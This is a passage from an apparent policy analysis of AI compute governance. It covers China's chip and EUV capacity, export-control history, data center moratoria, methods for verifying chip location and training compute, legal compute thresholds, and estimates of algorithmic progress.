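The 4% and 1% figures for Huawei's share are not comparable, because the 4% includes stockpiled and smuggled HBM and the slower memory, and the 1% excludes them all. People sometimes quote the two together as if Epoch AI expected Huawei's share to collapse, but the share based only on Chinese HBM doubles.

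Epoch AI splits the gap for Chinese HBM into two parts:

*Gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory*

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese chipmakers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 200×. By 2028, the expansion of the Chinese memory maker CXMT should cut the memory gap to 11×, but Nvidia's better chips widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to 9×, so the combined gap is still about 100×. Controls on memory will therefore matter less as China makes more of its own, and China's lack of EUV lithography machines will matter more.

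Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, even at the extremes of its ranges, though the forecast depends on chips that nobody has made yet. If Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's that year. In an optimistic case for 2030, with China devoting 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would produce several times that even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

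Chinese buyers also get less computing power for their money. At an assumed price of $20,000, the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 performs less than a third as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's B300. The two chips can move about the same amount of data from memory per dollar, which often matters more for serving users. Software is a further handicap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

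For at least the next few years, these shortages weaken Jensen Huang's warning that controls would let Huawei supply the rest of the world. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, starting with satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much electrical power the computers inside could use. Moving fans and water vapor suggested which buildings were running. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips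 were probably available when each building opened.

Three working buildings at Horinger contain an estimated 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has roughly 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2, or about 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as other figures suggest.

Horinger is still growing, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The electrical power available to its computers would roughly double from the current 170 megawatts, but their computing power would rise by only three quarters, partly because the next building will use Ascend 950 chips.

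One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may match or slightly exceed Horinger. A possible counterexample is the one-gigawatt site that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly built with only Chinese chips. Z.ai had switched on part of the site by July, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt of chips would equal almost 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's 2026 production, so the site probably has room for far more chips than Z.ai can get.

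### China's attempts to make its own machines

The controls will lose much of their effect if China learns to make EUV machines itself. A secret project in Shenzhen finished an EUV prototype in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Some of the engineers worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The prototype produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters revealed the project that December. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* gives 2028 as the government's target for working chips. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

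In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented a separate EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's commercial machines use hundreds. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), a Korean EUV specialist says that China may publicize such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

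AI Futures Project based its forecast on how long ASML took to get from demonstration machines to commercial chip production. It judged the Shenzhen prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began using ASML's EUV machines to make 5-nanometer chips commercially in 2020, so China would reach that point between 2037 and 2039 if it took the same 12 to 14 years. A second method, which counts from when each industry began serious work on EUV, gives 2038 to 2044.

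Only one company, ASML, has ever built a commercial EUV machine, so a comparison of China's progress with ASML's relies on a single case. China may be faster because it can skip ASML's dead ends, such as making the light with xenon before switching to tin, and can hire people who helped develop the machines. It may also get help from AI. But ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, including the German optics company Zeiss, and China has few firms of that quality.

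| Forecast or target | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | | Working chips from a prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | | Working chips around 2030 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | High-volume production of machines in two to five years | Not within ten years |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial production of 7-nanometer chips in the mid-2030s | Commercial production of 5-nanometer chips in the late 2030s |

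The dates for EUV conflict less than they appear to, because making a few working chips is much easier than making millions cheaply. ASML took well over a decade to get from the first to the second.

AI Futures Project's forecast for DUV may be too slow, because Reuters has since reported that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion machines. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a report that China plans to build only about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China can still buy one type of immersion machine from ASML, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop those sales.

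Huawei is also looking for a way to make better chips without EUV. It plans to stack two layers of circuits to fit in more transistors without printing them smaller. Most of the tools for joining the layers are outside US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei has tried the method on a phone chip but doesn't expect to use it for AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

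### Where the refused machines and memory go

These measures have slowed Chinese production, but there is little sign that they have slowed global production. The global stock of AI compute has kept growing about 3.3× a year since the broad controls of 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

HBM is scarce, so a stack that Samsung can't sell to Huawei will go to another chipmaker. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and Nvidia gets almost three times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does. By moving memory to the company that makes better use of it, the controls may have slightly increased the amount of AI compute in the world.

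The effect could grow as China builds a second supply chain. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment will rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. The memory maker YMTC used to buy about half its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving to factories that use mostly Chinese tools. By the 2030s, the world might have more chip factories than it would have without the controls, and the United States would have less influence over them.

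### US limits on supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control powerful computers during and after the Cold War. In the 1990s, it required licenses to export computers above a certain speed, which officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, companies could sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license. The limit for military buyers was 2,000. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the civilian limit five times in three years:

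| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| In force from 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7× a year, because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Congress had added to the problem in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. In 1999, Apple launched a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded this level. Buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster, so capping the speed of each machine did little to restrict their total computing power. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

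Earlier controls on fast computers restricted who could buy them but did not slow the industry. The controls failed to keep up with it because millions of people were buying the same kind of processor that went into the restricted machines. Current AI chips are easier to separate from consumer products because they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and fast connections between chips that a laptop doesn't have. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Unlike limits on finished computers, these restrictions slow a country's own chip production.

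Fixed limits still go out of date as hardware gets cheaper, and officials can again choose the wrong measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. A rule that counted only operations per second would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

### Data center moratoria

A government that can't limit chip production could try to limit the data centers that house the chips. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a moratorium on new data centers in the United States. He was worried about lost jobs, threats to democracy, and people losing control of superintelligent AI. Congress hasn't passed the legislation. The moratoria that governments have adopted are mostly local or temporary, and usually respond to concerns about electricity, water, land or noise.

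Local limits on new data centers have slowed growth in the places that adopted them, but companies could still build in other cities and countries, and some of the limits clearly moved construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and accepted new applications in 2022 under stricter conditions. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the largest data center markets in the region. Amsterdam paused new data centers for a year from 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s.

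Local opposition has blocked or delayed some data centers in the United States. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project. The same month, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a proposed data center called Project Blue, and the developer went ahead with plans to build it outside the city with a cooling system that used less water. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals don't measure lost computing power, because a company that loses one site can install its chips at another.

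A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, since the United States has most of the world's AI compute, but companies could still replace old chips in their existing data centers. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips perform 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the previous generation. If that is roughly right, a company could increase its computing power several times without a new building or more electricity. A moratorium that allowed replacements would therefore slow the growth of compute only while companies had few old chips to replace.

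### Power, memory and money

Even without a moratorium, shortages limit construction, though the shortages differ between countries. China is building power stations so quickly that Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe electricity as its advantage over the United States. But this doesn't make up for a lack of chips. If Huawei doubled the power supply at Horinger, the site would still have only a small fraction of the compute at Colossus 2.

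Memory is in short supply everywhere. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is reducing the amount it plans to put in its next flagship chip. The chip was initially reported to have about 1,000 gigabytes, but Nvidia has considered versions with as little as 192. The shortage is making the world's best hardware worse than its designers intended, but probably not for long, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030.

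A loss of investor confidence could slow the growth of AI hardware more than export controls, because AI companies are buying chips largely in the hope of future profits. Chip orders could then fall worldwide at once, which export controls have never achieved. The chips already in data centers would keep working, however, and a bankrupt company's creditors would want to sell them to someone who could use them.

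### Has any government tried to slow price-performance?

No government seems to have tried to slow the worldwide improvement in price-performance, and most try to speed it up. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize chip factories, and China supports its own chip industry through a national fund.

The closest precedent is probably a 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan. Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips at the time, and American competitors accused them of selling below cost. Japan agreed to prevent such sales in the United States and other countries. The two governments wanted to protect American chipmakers, not to slow the growth of computing. But memory became much more expensive for all buyers over the next two years, partly because of the agreement and partly because of strong demand. The agreement also made it easier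 for Samsung and other Korean companies, now the main makers of HBM, to enter the market.

Gwern's point about Moore's law still applies. The trend's persistence is poor evidence that it can't be slowed, because nobody has tried to slow it. The lack of attempts does suggest that governments have had little desire to do so. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do the most to slow the trend, and their companies earn enormous sums from improving chips.

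If those countries did agree to limit production, China could not make up the difference this decade. Holding Nvidia to its 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents a year would remove more than 70 million a year from the world's supply by 2028. Huawei, using Chinese memory, could replace about 1 million of those. Even on the optimistic estimate, Huawei's output in 2030 would replace no more than a quarter of the lost supply.

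Freezing chip designs without limiting production would do less to slow growth, because competition could still lower prices by cutting into Nvidia's profit margin. Limiting production would raise prices, because more buyers would compete for each chip.

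## Can governments find AI chips and check how they are used?

A rule about AI chips works only if somebody can tell when a company or country breaks it. Finding a giant data center is fairly easy, but learning what its chips have computed is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring chips, checking claims about them and enforcing rules on them. Ansari based the ratings on published research and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. "Ready now" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the method without fundamental research, and "needs research" means that the method is plausible but has no working prototype.

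| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Finding large clusters from their power use | Ready now for rough detection, near-term for recognizing AI work |
| Inspecting data centers | Ready now |
| Keeping a registry of chips | Near-term |
| Confirming a chip's location | Near-term with software, needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Recognizing training | Ready now if the user cooperates, near-term if not |
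| Counting a chip's operations | Needs research |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Making large runs require several parties' approval | Speculative |

A treaty between rivals would depend most on counting operations and proving how developers trained their models, which are among the least developed checks.

### Finding large data centers

Satellite photographs show a data center's buildings and cooling equipment, infrared images show its heat, and electricity records show how much power it draws. Private researchers already use some of this evidence, as Epoch AI did when it estimated the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger.

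Power use reveals little about what the computers are doing. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used a steady load of about 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation could use the same amount. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

Small clusters are also much harder to find. MIRI's draft agreement would make anyone with more than 16 H100s register them. Sixteen H100s and the servers that hold them draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 average American homes. No satellite could pick that out in a city. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to other checks, and limits its study to thousands of chips working for several months.

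Looking at a site from outside doesn't expose anyone's code or customers. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center without any new technology. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits to nuclear sites with cameras and records of nuclear material. A registry could track AI chips in a similar way if owners reported every sale and move of a chip until it was destroyed.

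Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. Suppose 1% of a data center's registered chips have disappeared. An inspector who asks to see 300 of them, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing:

*Chance of detection = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

This works only if the inspectors choose the chips and can look anywhere, which Nvidia apparently could not do at Megaspeed.

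Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. Officials would have to trace the millions that companies have already sold, using sales records, declarations and tips. New chips would be easier to register, because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023. A registry would tell governments how much computing power each company owned, but not what it used the chips for. Baker and colleagues suggest the registry could leave out people who own only a few chips.

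### Confirming where a chip is

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends a coded question that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It is probably within 1,000 kilometers, because signals move about a third more slowly through optical fiber. Comparing the times from several servers narrows down the area. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, says the method can identify which country a chip is in.

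Each chip uses a secret key to answer the check. As long as nobody else has the key, a chip can delay its reply but cannot send it early, so it cannot seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A more secure version would put a protective device beside each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

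Alphabet reportedly already tracks the chips in its own data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Nvidia has developed software that monitors the condition and inventory of a data center's chips, but customers install it themselves, and smugglers have no reason to do so. When Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had not confirmed that the software could determine a chip's location.

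People disagree about whether Nvidia could do this for all its exports. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, who said that when he raised the subject privately, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". It also quotes Nvidia's trade association, which called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. Those prototypes are good evidence that the method works, but not that it would work reliably on millions of chips.

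Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, though not necessarily location signals. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would also allow periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

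The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House added the bill to its final version of the annual defense bill in early December 2026. Congress had not yet passed it.

Location checks would help officials catch smuggled chips, but would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia. Knowing which country a chip is in isn't very intrusive. Disabling a chip whose location can't be confirmed is much more intrusive, because it could let the United States switch off computers that another country depends on. An early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that would disable chips without due process and excluded consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

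### Telling training from running a model

MIRI's agreement would let people run existing models but restrict the training of new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Chips that answer users can work in smaller groups, and they are busier when more people are asking questions. Cloud companies already collect data on power and network use that can show the difference. They can tell the two apart without looking at a customer's code or data, although the records reveal how much computing the customer does and when.

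Researchers have trained software to recognize these patterns. Ansari reports that it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even with that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false if training runs are rare. If 20 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on users who are trying to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of check too coarse to verify compliance with a rule by itself.

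Training a model is also becoming more like running one. Developers now do part of their training by having a model answer huge numbers of questions and rewarding the good answers, which involves much of the same computation as serving users.

Governments could limit how quickly chips exchange data outside small groups, instead of trying to recognize training. The chips could still serve users, but large training runs would be much slower. MIRI published a study of this idea in July 2026. No company makes chips with such limits built in. The limits also might not work for long, because newer training methods need less communication. Checking that chips are switched off would be simpler, according to *Notes on software-based compute usage verification*, but then nobody could use them.

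### Checking that a run stays below a threshold

To enforce a threshold, inspectors have to know how much computing a run used. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a data center with that many could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, or about 26 such runs in 30 days. If the company declares only one, it has to account for what the chips did during the rest of the month. A 4% error in the monthly total of computing would be as large as the declared run.

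Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the company do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there other chips that nobody declared? A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever was hardest for inspectors to answer, so being very good at the other three wouldn't help much. The researchers propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually address all four questions:

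| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Rivals may not trust the chip's design or manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors | Devices measure power use, and inspectors rerun parts of the declared work | Measurements from outside the chip are imprecise |
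| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments collect their own evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not for inspections. One proposal would add about 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with its own allowance of computation. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. But hardware security has a poor record, and engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, so a flaw could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

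Ansari cites an estimate that secure features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Rapid growth in the number of chips could make them spread faster. If every new chip had the features and the world's compute stock kept growing 2.5× a year, older chips would provide only 16% of total compute after two years. Those older chips would still equal tens of millions of H100s, enough for many large training runs.

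Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner because companies could add them to existing data centers. Inspectors could also rerun part of the training. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model's weights during a run, so an inspector could choose two snapshots, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and check that the result roughly matched. Doing this for a few random segments takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, outlines a system for existing data centers and asks other specialists to find its mistakes.

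These checks are the most intrusive, because a company's weights, data and code are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the country under inspection would control what information left the cluster, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Governments may find automatic enforcement harder to accept. Some of the engineers who proposed it now think it is unlikely, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

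Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so many people might notice a violation. Fewer people will be able to notice one as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

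Distributed training weakens many of these checks because each site can be smaller and less conspicuous. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Such models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest data centers. Ansari warns that if the method keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade. Mueller, who also opposes export controls, argues that governing AI compute would then require total control of distributed computing. That claim seems too strong while large models still need specialized chips from a few factories. Registries and whistleblowers could still help even if developers used many small sites.

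### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws use thresholds to decide which developers must report or test their models. They don't prohibit anyone from training a model above the threshold.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
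| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Published information about new models and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety plan from developers with revenue above $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
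| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety plans from large developers and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order also required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of about 50,000 H100s. The data center with 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days and California's in about four months. Grok 4's training run was well above both.

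Regulators depend on developers to report these figures honestly. Ansari found that neither the United States nor the EU had set up an independent technical way to check them. A company that understated its compute would still risk a leak or an investigation.

### Hooker's critique of thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a detailed criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Ansari quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small new models often outperform larger old ones. A law that counts only training compute would miss improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it more computing power to work out each answer.

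Supporters reply that a threshold is a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, so it doesn't have to measure their danger precisely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls compute an indirect but practical proxy for risk. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. The paper proposes using tests to adjust the threshold instead, lowering it when developers reach the same ability with less compute. The European Commission can already change the EU threshold without a new act of the full parliament.

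Using a compute threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly, but the filter can still miss dangerous models. Some small models trained for biology or hacking could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Thresholds therefore work best alongside rules that cover particular abilities. The lower threshold for biological models in the US order was an attempt at this.

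Hooker's point about computing power used after training soon became more important. In late 2024, OpenAI released a "reasoning" model, which produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports that on some tests such models performed as well as ordinary ones trained with ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold on training compute doesn't account for this extra ability.

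Training compute still matters. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on a set of graduate-level science questions. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or pieces of text, to reach the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the study's own summary figure is about 25. The benefit of longer reasoning also levelled off, and models with more training stayed ahead whatever the length. The data are limited, and developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so it is uncertain exactly how many extra tokens make up for less training compute.

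Developers might also have a model reason at length to produce better training material for the next one. Public data don't show how much they do this, but the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a median of about 73× a year on one group of tests.

California and New York adopted their thresholds after Hooker's paper, and both added a test based on revenue. California also requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. These changes fit the idea of using a compute threshold as a first filter. If regulators set a reporting threshold too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary paperwork. MIRI's proposed ban needs much more accurate limits, because a limit set too low would block a useful model, and a dangerous model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

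## Do better algorithms cancel out limits on hardware?

Better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute, and the estimates of their progress that Barnett cites range from 3× to 60× a year. But researchers also need compute to discover and test better methods, so limits on hardware might slow that progress.

### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

The figure of about 3× a year, which MIRI's draft agreement assumes, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's errors shrink as it gets larger and trains on more data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra size and extra data, and that both bonuses grow at a steady rate:

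*Error = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β*

They chose the values of A, B, α and β that best fit the models' results. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the two bonuses multiply. For example, if better methods doubled effective model size every 24 months and effective data every 12, they would double effective compute every 8 months. The actual estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, or a little under 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

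Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025, comparing their scores on an index that averages ten tests of ability. For each of a dozen score levels, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

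The individual lines range from about 2× a year at one score level to 30,000× at another. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. Algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week, so the line overstates how fast they were improving. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×.

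He also compared two models from the same company, Alibaba. The newer one was released seven and a half months after the older one and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40× reduction per year. But it also writes much longer answers, so using it takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving in training. One critic of the method still forecast that the compute needed for a given score would fall about 13× over the following year.

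Other estimates lie in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated 6× a year, but its main calculation depends on just 12 models from Meta's Llama series. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed 10×. He pointed out that his earlier study had wrongly assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

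| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64×, using later data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× or 60×, depending on the average | 2× to 200×, around his own estimate of 20× |

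### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers learn to reproduce an ability that some model already has. This is easier than being first, because a later developer knows the goal is achievable and can often use the earlier model to train the new one. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. But the usual figures leave out the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first.

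Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help a developer build a model more capable than any existing one. It is harder to measure because a researcher would have to know how good a model from, say, 2012 could have been with very expensive training, which nobody tried at the time.

The relevant rate depends on when a government acts. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, the slower frontier rate is the better guide. Once a company has trained one, other developers can try to copy it, and the government has to plan for the faster catch-up rate. This is another reason to act early, as Barnett advises, although developers can already copy today's models.

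### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous model would take C operations to train today and the law forbids runs above T. If better methods divide the requirement by g every year, it falls to C ÷ gᵗ after t years. The threshold stops working when this equals T:

*t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)*

With C at 10²⁷ FLOP and T at 10²⁴, MIRI's limit for new models, the requirement has to fall a thousandfold:

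| Yearly progress | Years the threshold lasts | Extra years from a threshold ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 20× | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Nobody knows the true value of C. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁶ FLOP, the time the threshold provides would fall by as much as the last column adds.

Lowering the threshold every year leads to the same difficulty as shrinking MIRI's cluster limit. If algorithms improve 10× a year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²¹ after three years, and one H100 running at half its top speed could do that much computation in 12 days.

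MIRI's limit on unregistered clusters wouldn't add much time either. In one year, 16 H100s at half speed could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. The compute needed for a dangerous model would fall from the legal threshold to that level in about eight months if algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, or two months if they became 60× more efficient.

These calculations assume that a limit on compute has no effect on research. If the limit cut algorithmic progress from 10× to 3× a year, the threshold would last more than six years instead of three.

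### How many chips researchers need

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much past research would have been possible under strict limits on compute. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. In his simulations, limiting researchers either to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the improvements.

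Nine of the 36 algorithmic improvements needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Even the transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop and test. Sixteen H100s at half speed could do that much computation in under an hour.

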